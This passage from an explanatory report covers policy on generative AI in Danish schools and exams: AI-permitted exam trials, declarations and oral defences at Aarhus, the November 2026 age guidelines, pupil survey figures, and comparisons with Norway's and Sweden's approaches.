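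Opponents can reply that a rule may be useful even if some people break it, and that permission creates new rules that are just as hard to enforce. If students may use AI for ideas but not for writing, examiners still cannot tell how they used it. This is a good objection to partial permission, but it is weaker against an exam like the one in marketing, where students may use AI for any part of the report. The difficulty of enforcing bans also does not support allowing AI in written exams at school, where the ban is far easier to enforce.

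Allowing AI in exams might also train students' judgement. Exams influence what teachers teach, and in the marketing trial teachers brought AI into lessons because students could use it in the exam. In Strandby and colleagues' survey, 86% of students had used AI in class. With a teacher present, they could learn to check a chatbot's sources or notice when it used a marketing concept wrongly.

But the evaluation did not test whether they learned this. Students need to know the subject to see that a fluent answer is wrong, and the Turkish mathematics experiment showed that practising with an ordinary chatbot can leave them knowing less. If AI in exams is to train judgement, examiners will have to ask students which of the chatbot's suggestions they rejected and why.

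### The case against

Some students may pay for the best model while others use a free version, so differences in grades could reflect their parents' income. Schools can reduce this problem by giving everyone the same tool. Aarhus does this with a basic version of Microsoft Copilot, which is roughly equivalent to the free ChatGPT, according to Aarhus University's *Now you're allowed to use GAI in your exams*.

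A free tool guarantees every student a minimum, but students can still pay for a better one. During an hour of preparation at school, schools could use their network to block every tool except the common one, although the English trial allowed any tool. Inequality would remain at home even under a ban, because students who are willing to cheat can also pay for a better model.

The objection about hidden gaps in skill is more serious. A student who can always use a chatbot may never find out that they cannot structure an argument or write a correct English sentence. The usual reply is to test students both with and without AI, as the expert group recommended. The English trial did this within a single subject, so a student who got through the oral exam with a chatbot's help still had to write by hand.

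The product exam in the marketing trial is the only exam in the subject, so only the conversation can reveal a gap between the product and what the student knows. This is easier to defend in marketing than in a language, because hhx students have to show in other exams that they can write. If every subject used this format, though, a student could finish school without writing much alone under supervision.

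Finally, grades may reflect the AI tool rather than the student's ability. The 7.5 average in marketing is a reason for concern, even if AI was only part of the reason for it. Universities admit students partly on their average grades, so if one subject's exam gives a point more than it used to, students who take it gain an unfair advantage. Supporters can answer that the oral exam lets examiners correct the grade, but this works only if examiners are willing to depart substantially from the grade they had in mind after reading the report. They could avoid the problem by not setting a provisional grade until they have heard the student.

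### Declarations and the dispute at Aarhus

Danske Gymnasier and GL want students to declare their use of AI, as Aarhus University already requires for take-home exams. Students there who use AI must hand in a form explaining how they used it, and cite AI-generated text and images as they would any other source. Examiners do not grade the form, and students do not need one for exams on campus. The university treats AI use that breaks the rules as cheating.

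In principle, the form lets honest students disclose their use of AI safely. Løvschall and Klausen, two examiners in the university's dentistry programme, doubt that it works that way. In *Bachelor's projects written using AI should have an oral defence*, an opinion piece for the university newspaper, they argue that some students will hide their use of AI because they fear that examiners will see it as cheating.

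They complained mainly that the programme had just abolished the oral defence of the bachelor's project, although students could now use AI to write it. They accepted AI in exams, but wrote that without a defence, examiners could not tell how much of an excellent project was due to AI, or give fair individual grades to students who had written a project together. They thought a 20- to 30-minute conversation would show how well each student understood the topic.

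Løvschall and Klausen do not discuss why the programme dropped the defence. It may have done so to save examiners' time, which would be reasonable if the defence rarely changed a grade. Løvschall and Klausen also overstate how accurately a defence can show what a student contributed, but they are right about the timing. Psychology, at the same university, was adding an oral defence to its master's thesis while dentistry was removing one from its bachelor's project.

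The dispute is also relevant to the SSO, where the ministry has done the reverse of the dentistry programme by introducing a defence and keeping the ban on AI. If the ministry later allows declared use, the defence will matter more, because examiners can ask students to explain their declarations. A student who writes that a chatbot "helped with the structure" should be able to describe the first outline and what changed. The ministry would also have to promise that declaring a permitted use cannot by itself lower the grade, because otherwise students would be safest declaring nothing.

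## What applies to younger pupils, and what have Norway and Sweden done?

Danish pupils should not use generative AI for schoolwork before 7th grade, when most are 13, according to guidelines that the National Agency for Education and Quality issued on 25 November 2026. This is advice, so a teacher who lets a 5th-grade class use ChatGPT does not break a ban. Norway chose the same age five months earlier, also without a legal ban. Sweden's government has so far concentrated on cheating and is waiting for a review.

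### The guidelines of November 2026

The August package applied only to upper secondary schools, but these guidelines cover the *grundskole*. Teaching there should by default not use generative AI in any grade, according to B.T.'s *Minister* (2026), a report by the news agency Ritzau. From 4th to 6th grade, pupils should gain a basic understanding of the technology. They should start using it for schoolwork in 7th to 9th grade at the earliest, and only when it helps them learn the subject. A school can therefore keep chatbots out until 9th grade and still follow the guidelines.

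Heunicke said that children must learn to read, write and do arithmetic themselves, and should gradually learn to understand and use the technology once they have a solid foundation.

Teachers will probably find it hardest to separate learning about AI from using it. A 5th-grade teacher who shows a chatbot's answer on the classroom screen and asks the class to find the mistakes is teaching about AI. If the pupils type in the questions themselves, they are using it two years before the rules allow.

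The ministry and the agency had drafted stricter rules that would have ruled out teaching with AI until 8th grade, starting in September, according to Politiken's *Undervisningsministeriet var klar med strikse ai-rammer for folkeskolen, men blev bremset* (2026). The draft applied a precautionary principle under which generative AI would have as small a role as possible in the *folkeskole*, the municipal school. The draft never took effect, and industry was lobbying for pupils to use AI from 4th grade.

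The final guidelines came out three days after Politiken's article, with an age limit one year lower than in the draft. Lobbying may have contributed to the lower limit, but it could also be because Danish schools already treat 7th to 9th grade as a separate stage. Politiken called the draft a ban, but the draft had "guidelines" in its title, so it would probably not have been legally binding either.

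### What changed from the 2025 recommendations?

The agency had already published seven recommendations for the *folkeskole* at the end of June 2025, a date given by Aarhus Kommune (2025), the municipality of Denmark's second-largest city. In the English summary by the EU's education network, Eurydice's *Denmark* (2025), their purpose was to encourage the use of generative AI to support learning and to teach pupils to reflect critically on it. The agency advised schools to:

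1. develop a common framework for using generative AI
2. choose tools that comply with the GDPR
3. help staff discuss what the technology can and cannot do
4. improve teachers' knowledge and skills
5. use AI only when it serves an educational purpose
6. talk to pupils about when and how they may use it in each subject
7. tell parents about the school's approach.

None of the seven contains an age limit. The agency wrote in Børne- og Undervisningsministeriet's *Anbefalinger om brug af generativ AI i undervisningen i folkeskolen* (2025) that it was neither for nor against generative AI. It advised caution because there was little evidence about the long-term effects on learning. But it also wanted schools to think less about cheating and more about learning, for instance by having pupils use a chatbot for feedback or to practise arguing a point.

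| | Recommendations, June 2025 | Guidelines, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Each school finds its own balance | Teaching without generative AI |
| Up to 3rd grade | No age limit, though the agency quoted advice to use much less AI here | No use |
| 4th to 6th grade | Sample exercises with AI | Pupils learn about AI but do not use it |
| 7th to 9th grade | Use when it makes educational sense | Use only when it helps learning in the subject |
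| Final exams | No AI | No change announced |
| Legal force | Advice | Advice |

The rule for the oldest pupils has changed least. It closely resembles the fifth recommendation from 2025 but is slightly narrower. The only accepted reason for using AI in a subject is now learning in the subject itself, whereas in 2025 the agency also accepted *digital dannelse*, roughly the education of competent and critical users of technology.

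The change is much larger for 4th to 6th grade. In one of the agency's 2025 exercises, for Danish lessons in 6th to 9th grade, pupils study how a chatbot's texts change as it gets more detail about the sender, recipient and purpose. A 6th-grade class can now do this only if the teacher operates the chatbot, and perhaps not even then. Another exercise is for *natur/teknologi*, a science subject that Danish schools teach only up to 6th grade. The agency is in effect advising against some of its own teaching material after 17 months.

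The idea of linking AI use to age came from the expert group on ChatGPT, which wanted schools to introduce AI as pupils acquired basic skills. The agency quoted this in 2025 but left each school to decide what it meant. In 2026 the agency tied it to specific grade levels.

### How much do guidelines bind a school?

Under the Act on the *folkeskole*, the school board approves teaching materials, and the school and its teachers decide how to teach. The agency's guidelines do not change that. The ban on AI in the final exams is different because it is part of an executive order. It also covers preparation time if the work pupils produce during that time counts towards the grade.

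Advice can still have an effect if municipalities adopt it. Mariagerfjord Kommune (2026), a municipality in northern Jutland, told parents that its schools followed the ministry's recommendations. It said AI could help with developing ideas, structuring texts and asking questions. To keep following the ministry's recommendations, it will have to limit most of these uses to pupils in 7th grade and above.

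Many schools seem to have done little with the 2025 advice. According to B.T., only 29% of heads said in 2026 that their school had common guidelines on AI in teaching and schoolwork, although a common framework was the agency's first recommendation. The new guidelines may work somewhat better because they require less of schools. A school without a policy now has a national default, whereas in 2025 the agency only encouraged schools to write their own.

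Two days before the guidelines came out, Ask Dyrby Holm, director of the organisation Digital Ansvar ("Digital Responsibility"), said that too few schools and municipalities had taken a position on AI. He also pointed out that blocking websites is not enough, because ordinary sites now have AI functions built in (Klingert, 2026, in *Digital Ansvar*). A 4th-grade teacher who wants to follow the guidelines still has to deal with these functions in programs the class already uses.

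The government took a much firmer approach to phones. On 23 November it agreed with two left-wing parties, Enhedslisten and Alternativet, to ban them up to and including 10th grade from autumn 2027. The deal also requires school networks to filter out sites without educational relevance, according to Digi.no's *Danmark innfører mobilforbud i grunnskolen* (2026). The German news agency dpa reported in taz's *Handyverbot in dänischen Schulen* that a bill is due in the current session of parliament.

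Enhedslisten's education spokesperson, Leila Stockmarr, said the agreement made it clear that AI did not belong in the primary grades and that schools should limit it in all classrooms. She cited Norway's experience. But according to Fakti.bg's *Denmark proposes ban on mobile phones in schools*, the deal's binding parts concern phones and filters, and each municipality and school will choose which sites to block. The named targets are social media, games and online shopping.

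The filter could still become the closest thing to a binding AI rule for younger pupils. If pupils should not use chatbots before 7th grade, a school will find it hard to argue that ChatGPT is educationally relevant for a 4th-grader. A school with both 4th- and 8th-graders would need separate filter settings for them.

### How many younger pupils use AI?

The ministry published new survey figures with the guidelines. Of the 6th and 8th graders who answered, 44% used AI for school tasks, in lessons or at home. B.T. reported what these pupils used it for, and the last column of the table converts those figures into shares of all pupils.

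| Purpose | Share of pupils who use AI for schoolwork | Approximate share of all pupils |
|---|---|---|
| Having something explained | 70% | 31% |
| Getting ideas for a task | 68% | 30% |
| Getting the answer without solving the task | 23% | 10% |

So about one pupil in ten has AI do the work at least some of the time. The 23% is not a share of all pupils.

The figures come from the *Grundskolepanel*, a survey the agency first ran in 2024 and is repeating every other year until 2030. The agency sends questionnaires to school heads and to selected teachers, *pædagoger* (staff trained in child development) and pupils at municipal and independent schools, according to Børne- og Undervisningsministeriet's *Sådan behandler vi oplysninger om elever* (2026). It can identify pupils because it stores their answers with their civil registration numbers. But Børne- og Undervisningsministeriet (2026)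 promises that schools and municipalities cannot see the answers, so a pupil can admit to skipping the work without the teacher finding out.

Ritzau did not report how many pupils answered in 2026. In the 2024 round, 11,619 pupils in the same two grades answered a question about digital devices (Børne- og Undervisningsministeriet, 2024). With a sample of that size, the 44% would have a margin of error of about one percentage point, or slightly more if the agency surveyed whole classes. Misunderstandings are probably a bigger source of error, since a 12-year-old may not count reading the AI summary at the top of a web search as using AI.

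The one-in-ten figure is far lower than that in a study by Børns Vilkår, the children's charity, in which six in ten 9th-graders cheated with AI. Pupils are unlikely to change that much between 8th and 9th grade, so the two surveys probably asked about different things. "Cheating" can include much more than getting a finished answer.

The teachers' and pupils' answers fit together fairly well, although teachers seem more worried than the pupils' answers would justify. About half of teachers across the grades, and 84% of those in 8th grade, were concerned that *some* pupils use AI to cheat. In a class of 24, one pupil in ten is two or three pupils, enough for nearly every teacher to answer yes.

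One in five 4th-grade teachers said they used generative AI with their pupils in lessons. Under the guidelines, most of these teachers should change what they do, though some may only have been showing the class how a chatbot works.

### The national strategy

The government also promised an AI strategy for all schools and the education sector as a whole. The strategy was in preparation in August 2026, according to TRT Haber's *Danimarka'da okullara yapay zeka ile kopyaya karşı sözlü savunma şartı getirildi* and other reports on the August package. As of early December, the government does not appear to have published the strategy or a release date.

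Christina Egelund, the higher education minister, had called such a strategy a main priority on 24 July. She was responding to warnings from several external examiners at Copenhagen Business School about students' use of AI, according to B.T.'s *Minister vil have strategi for brug af kunstig intelligens på uddannelser* (2026). Her ministry covers universities and Heunicke's covers schools, so the two ministers will have to agree on anything that applies to the whole sector.

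The November guidelines may turn out to be the first part of the strategy, but none of the reports describes them that way. The largest gap appears when students move from 9th grade to upper secondary school. A 15-year-old now has national guidelines for using AI in 9th grade, but the next year the same student may get rules for homework that depend on the school or the teacher.

### Norway

Norway's government presented recommendations for the whole of school at once. The prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, announced them in June 2026, and the government asked Utdanningsdirektoratet, the national education directorate, to issue them. Digi.no's *Klar beskjed fra regjeringen* lists what the government wanted them to contain:

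- Pupils in 1st to 7th grade should, as a main rule, not have access to AI.
- Pupils in 8th to 10th grade can use it gradually and carefully, once their teachers know enough about it.
- Students in upper secondary school should learn to use it appropriately, to prepare for further study and work.

Pupils who need AI-based tools for particular reasons will keep them. The education minister, Kari Nessa Nordtun, said that the youngest pupils lack the knowledge, critical reflection and self-regulation to use AI well. She did not want to repeat the mistake of giving young children digital devices uncritically. The government also pointed to falling results in international tests and to the one in four Norwegian pupils who read below the OECD's minimum level for further education and work.

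Norway's falling results show that it has a problem with reading, but they don't show that chatbots caused it. The experiments on AI and learning are more relevant, but few of them involve children this young. Both governments are cautious because they don't have good evidence about primary pupils. That is defensible, since a child who starts at 13 still has several years to learn to use a chatbot before leaving school.

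In a 2025 survey, 65% of heads in Norwegian primary schools and 89% in lower secondary schools said their pupils used AI. The leader of Utdanningsforbundet, the largest teachers' union, welcomed clearer guidelines but said that removing access for every primary pupil seemed very intrusive. Ola Svenneby of the Conservative party, Høyre, called the government surprisingly passive for announcing something parliament had already decided. In May, parliament had voted unanimously for clear guidelines adapted to pupils' age.

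The recommendations took effect in September, according to TechRadar's *Forbudt for børn*, which calls them a ban in its headline. The government itself calls them "recommendations", a distinction that makes little difference to a 10-year-old whose school follows them but matters more to the school.

### Sweden

The number of students suspended or warned for unauthorised use of AI in Swedish schools rose by 688% between 2023 and 2025, Antena 3 reported, citing the Guardian. This figure is the main reason Swedish schools appear in the coverage of Denmark. Neither Antena 3 nor TRT Haber names the study or gives absolute numbers.

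An increase of 688% means the 2025 figure was almost eight times the 2023 figure. That could be a rise from 10 cases to 79 or from 1,000 to 7,880, which would be very different problems. The 2023 figure was probably low, because ChatGPT had existed for only about a month when that year began. The number of students caught also rises when teachers become more alert.

It is also unclear whether the figure concerns schools. The Guardian refers to "students", which can mean schoolchildren or university students, and warnings and suspensions are the two penalties Swedish universities use for cheating. Swedish schools can also warn and suspend pupils. Until someone identifies the study, the figure is good evidence that Swedish institutions punish AI cheating more often than they used to, but we can infer little from it about 13-year-olds.

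Sweden's government has commissioned a review of how schools handle cheating with AI, due to report in April 2027. Lotta Edholm, then minister for upper secondary education, announced it in January 2026. She said there was no reason to ignore cheating, which could distort grades and in the long run leave pupils without the knowledge they should have. The review has a similar starting point to Denmark's August package, but Denmark acted first and has not announced a comparable study of what its schools do.

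### The same age, with different rules behind it

In both Denmark and Norway, pupils reach the limit in the calendar year they turn 13, which is also the minimum age for using ChatGPT. Denmark sets the limit at 7th grade and Norway at 8th, but Norwegian children start 1st grade a year younger. The earlier Danish draft, which never took effect, would have been stricter than Norway's recommendations.

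| | Denmark | Norway | Sweden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pupils may start using AI | 7th grade, about age 13 | 8th grade, about age 13 | No national age limit in the reports |
| Condition for use | It helps learning in the subject | Teachers have the necessary skills | – |
| Form | Guidelines from the agency | Recommendations, after a unanimous vote in parliament | Government review due in April 2027 |
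| AI in lessons for younger pupils | Advised against, not illegal | Advised against, not illegal | Unclear |

Norway's advice has more political weight because parliament asked for it, but that does not make it binding on teachers. Norway also makes teachers' skills a condition for letting pupils use AI. In Denmark, the agency recommended in 2025 that schools develop those skills, but Ritzau's account of the new guidelines mentions no such condition. This could matter because a Danish 7th-grade teacher who knows little about chatbots still has to judge when one would help pupils learn.

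Sweden is willing to legislate on technology in the classroom. It introduced a national phone ban in compulsory school for the autumn term of 2026, according to Omni's *Danmark inför mobilförbud i skolan nästa år*, a year before Denmark plans to. A phone ban is easier to write into law than a ban on generative AI, because a teacher can see a phone and collect it in the morning. An AI ban would have to define which functions in a word processor or search engine count, and lawmakers would have to revise the definition whenever the products changed.
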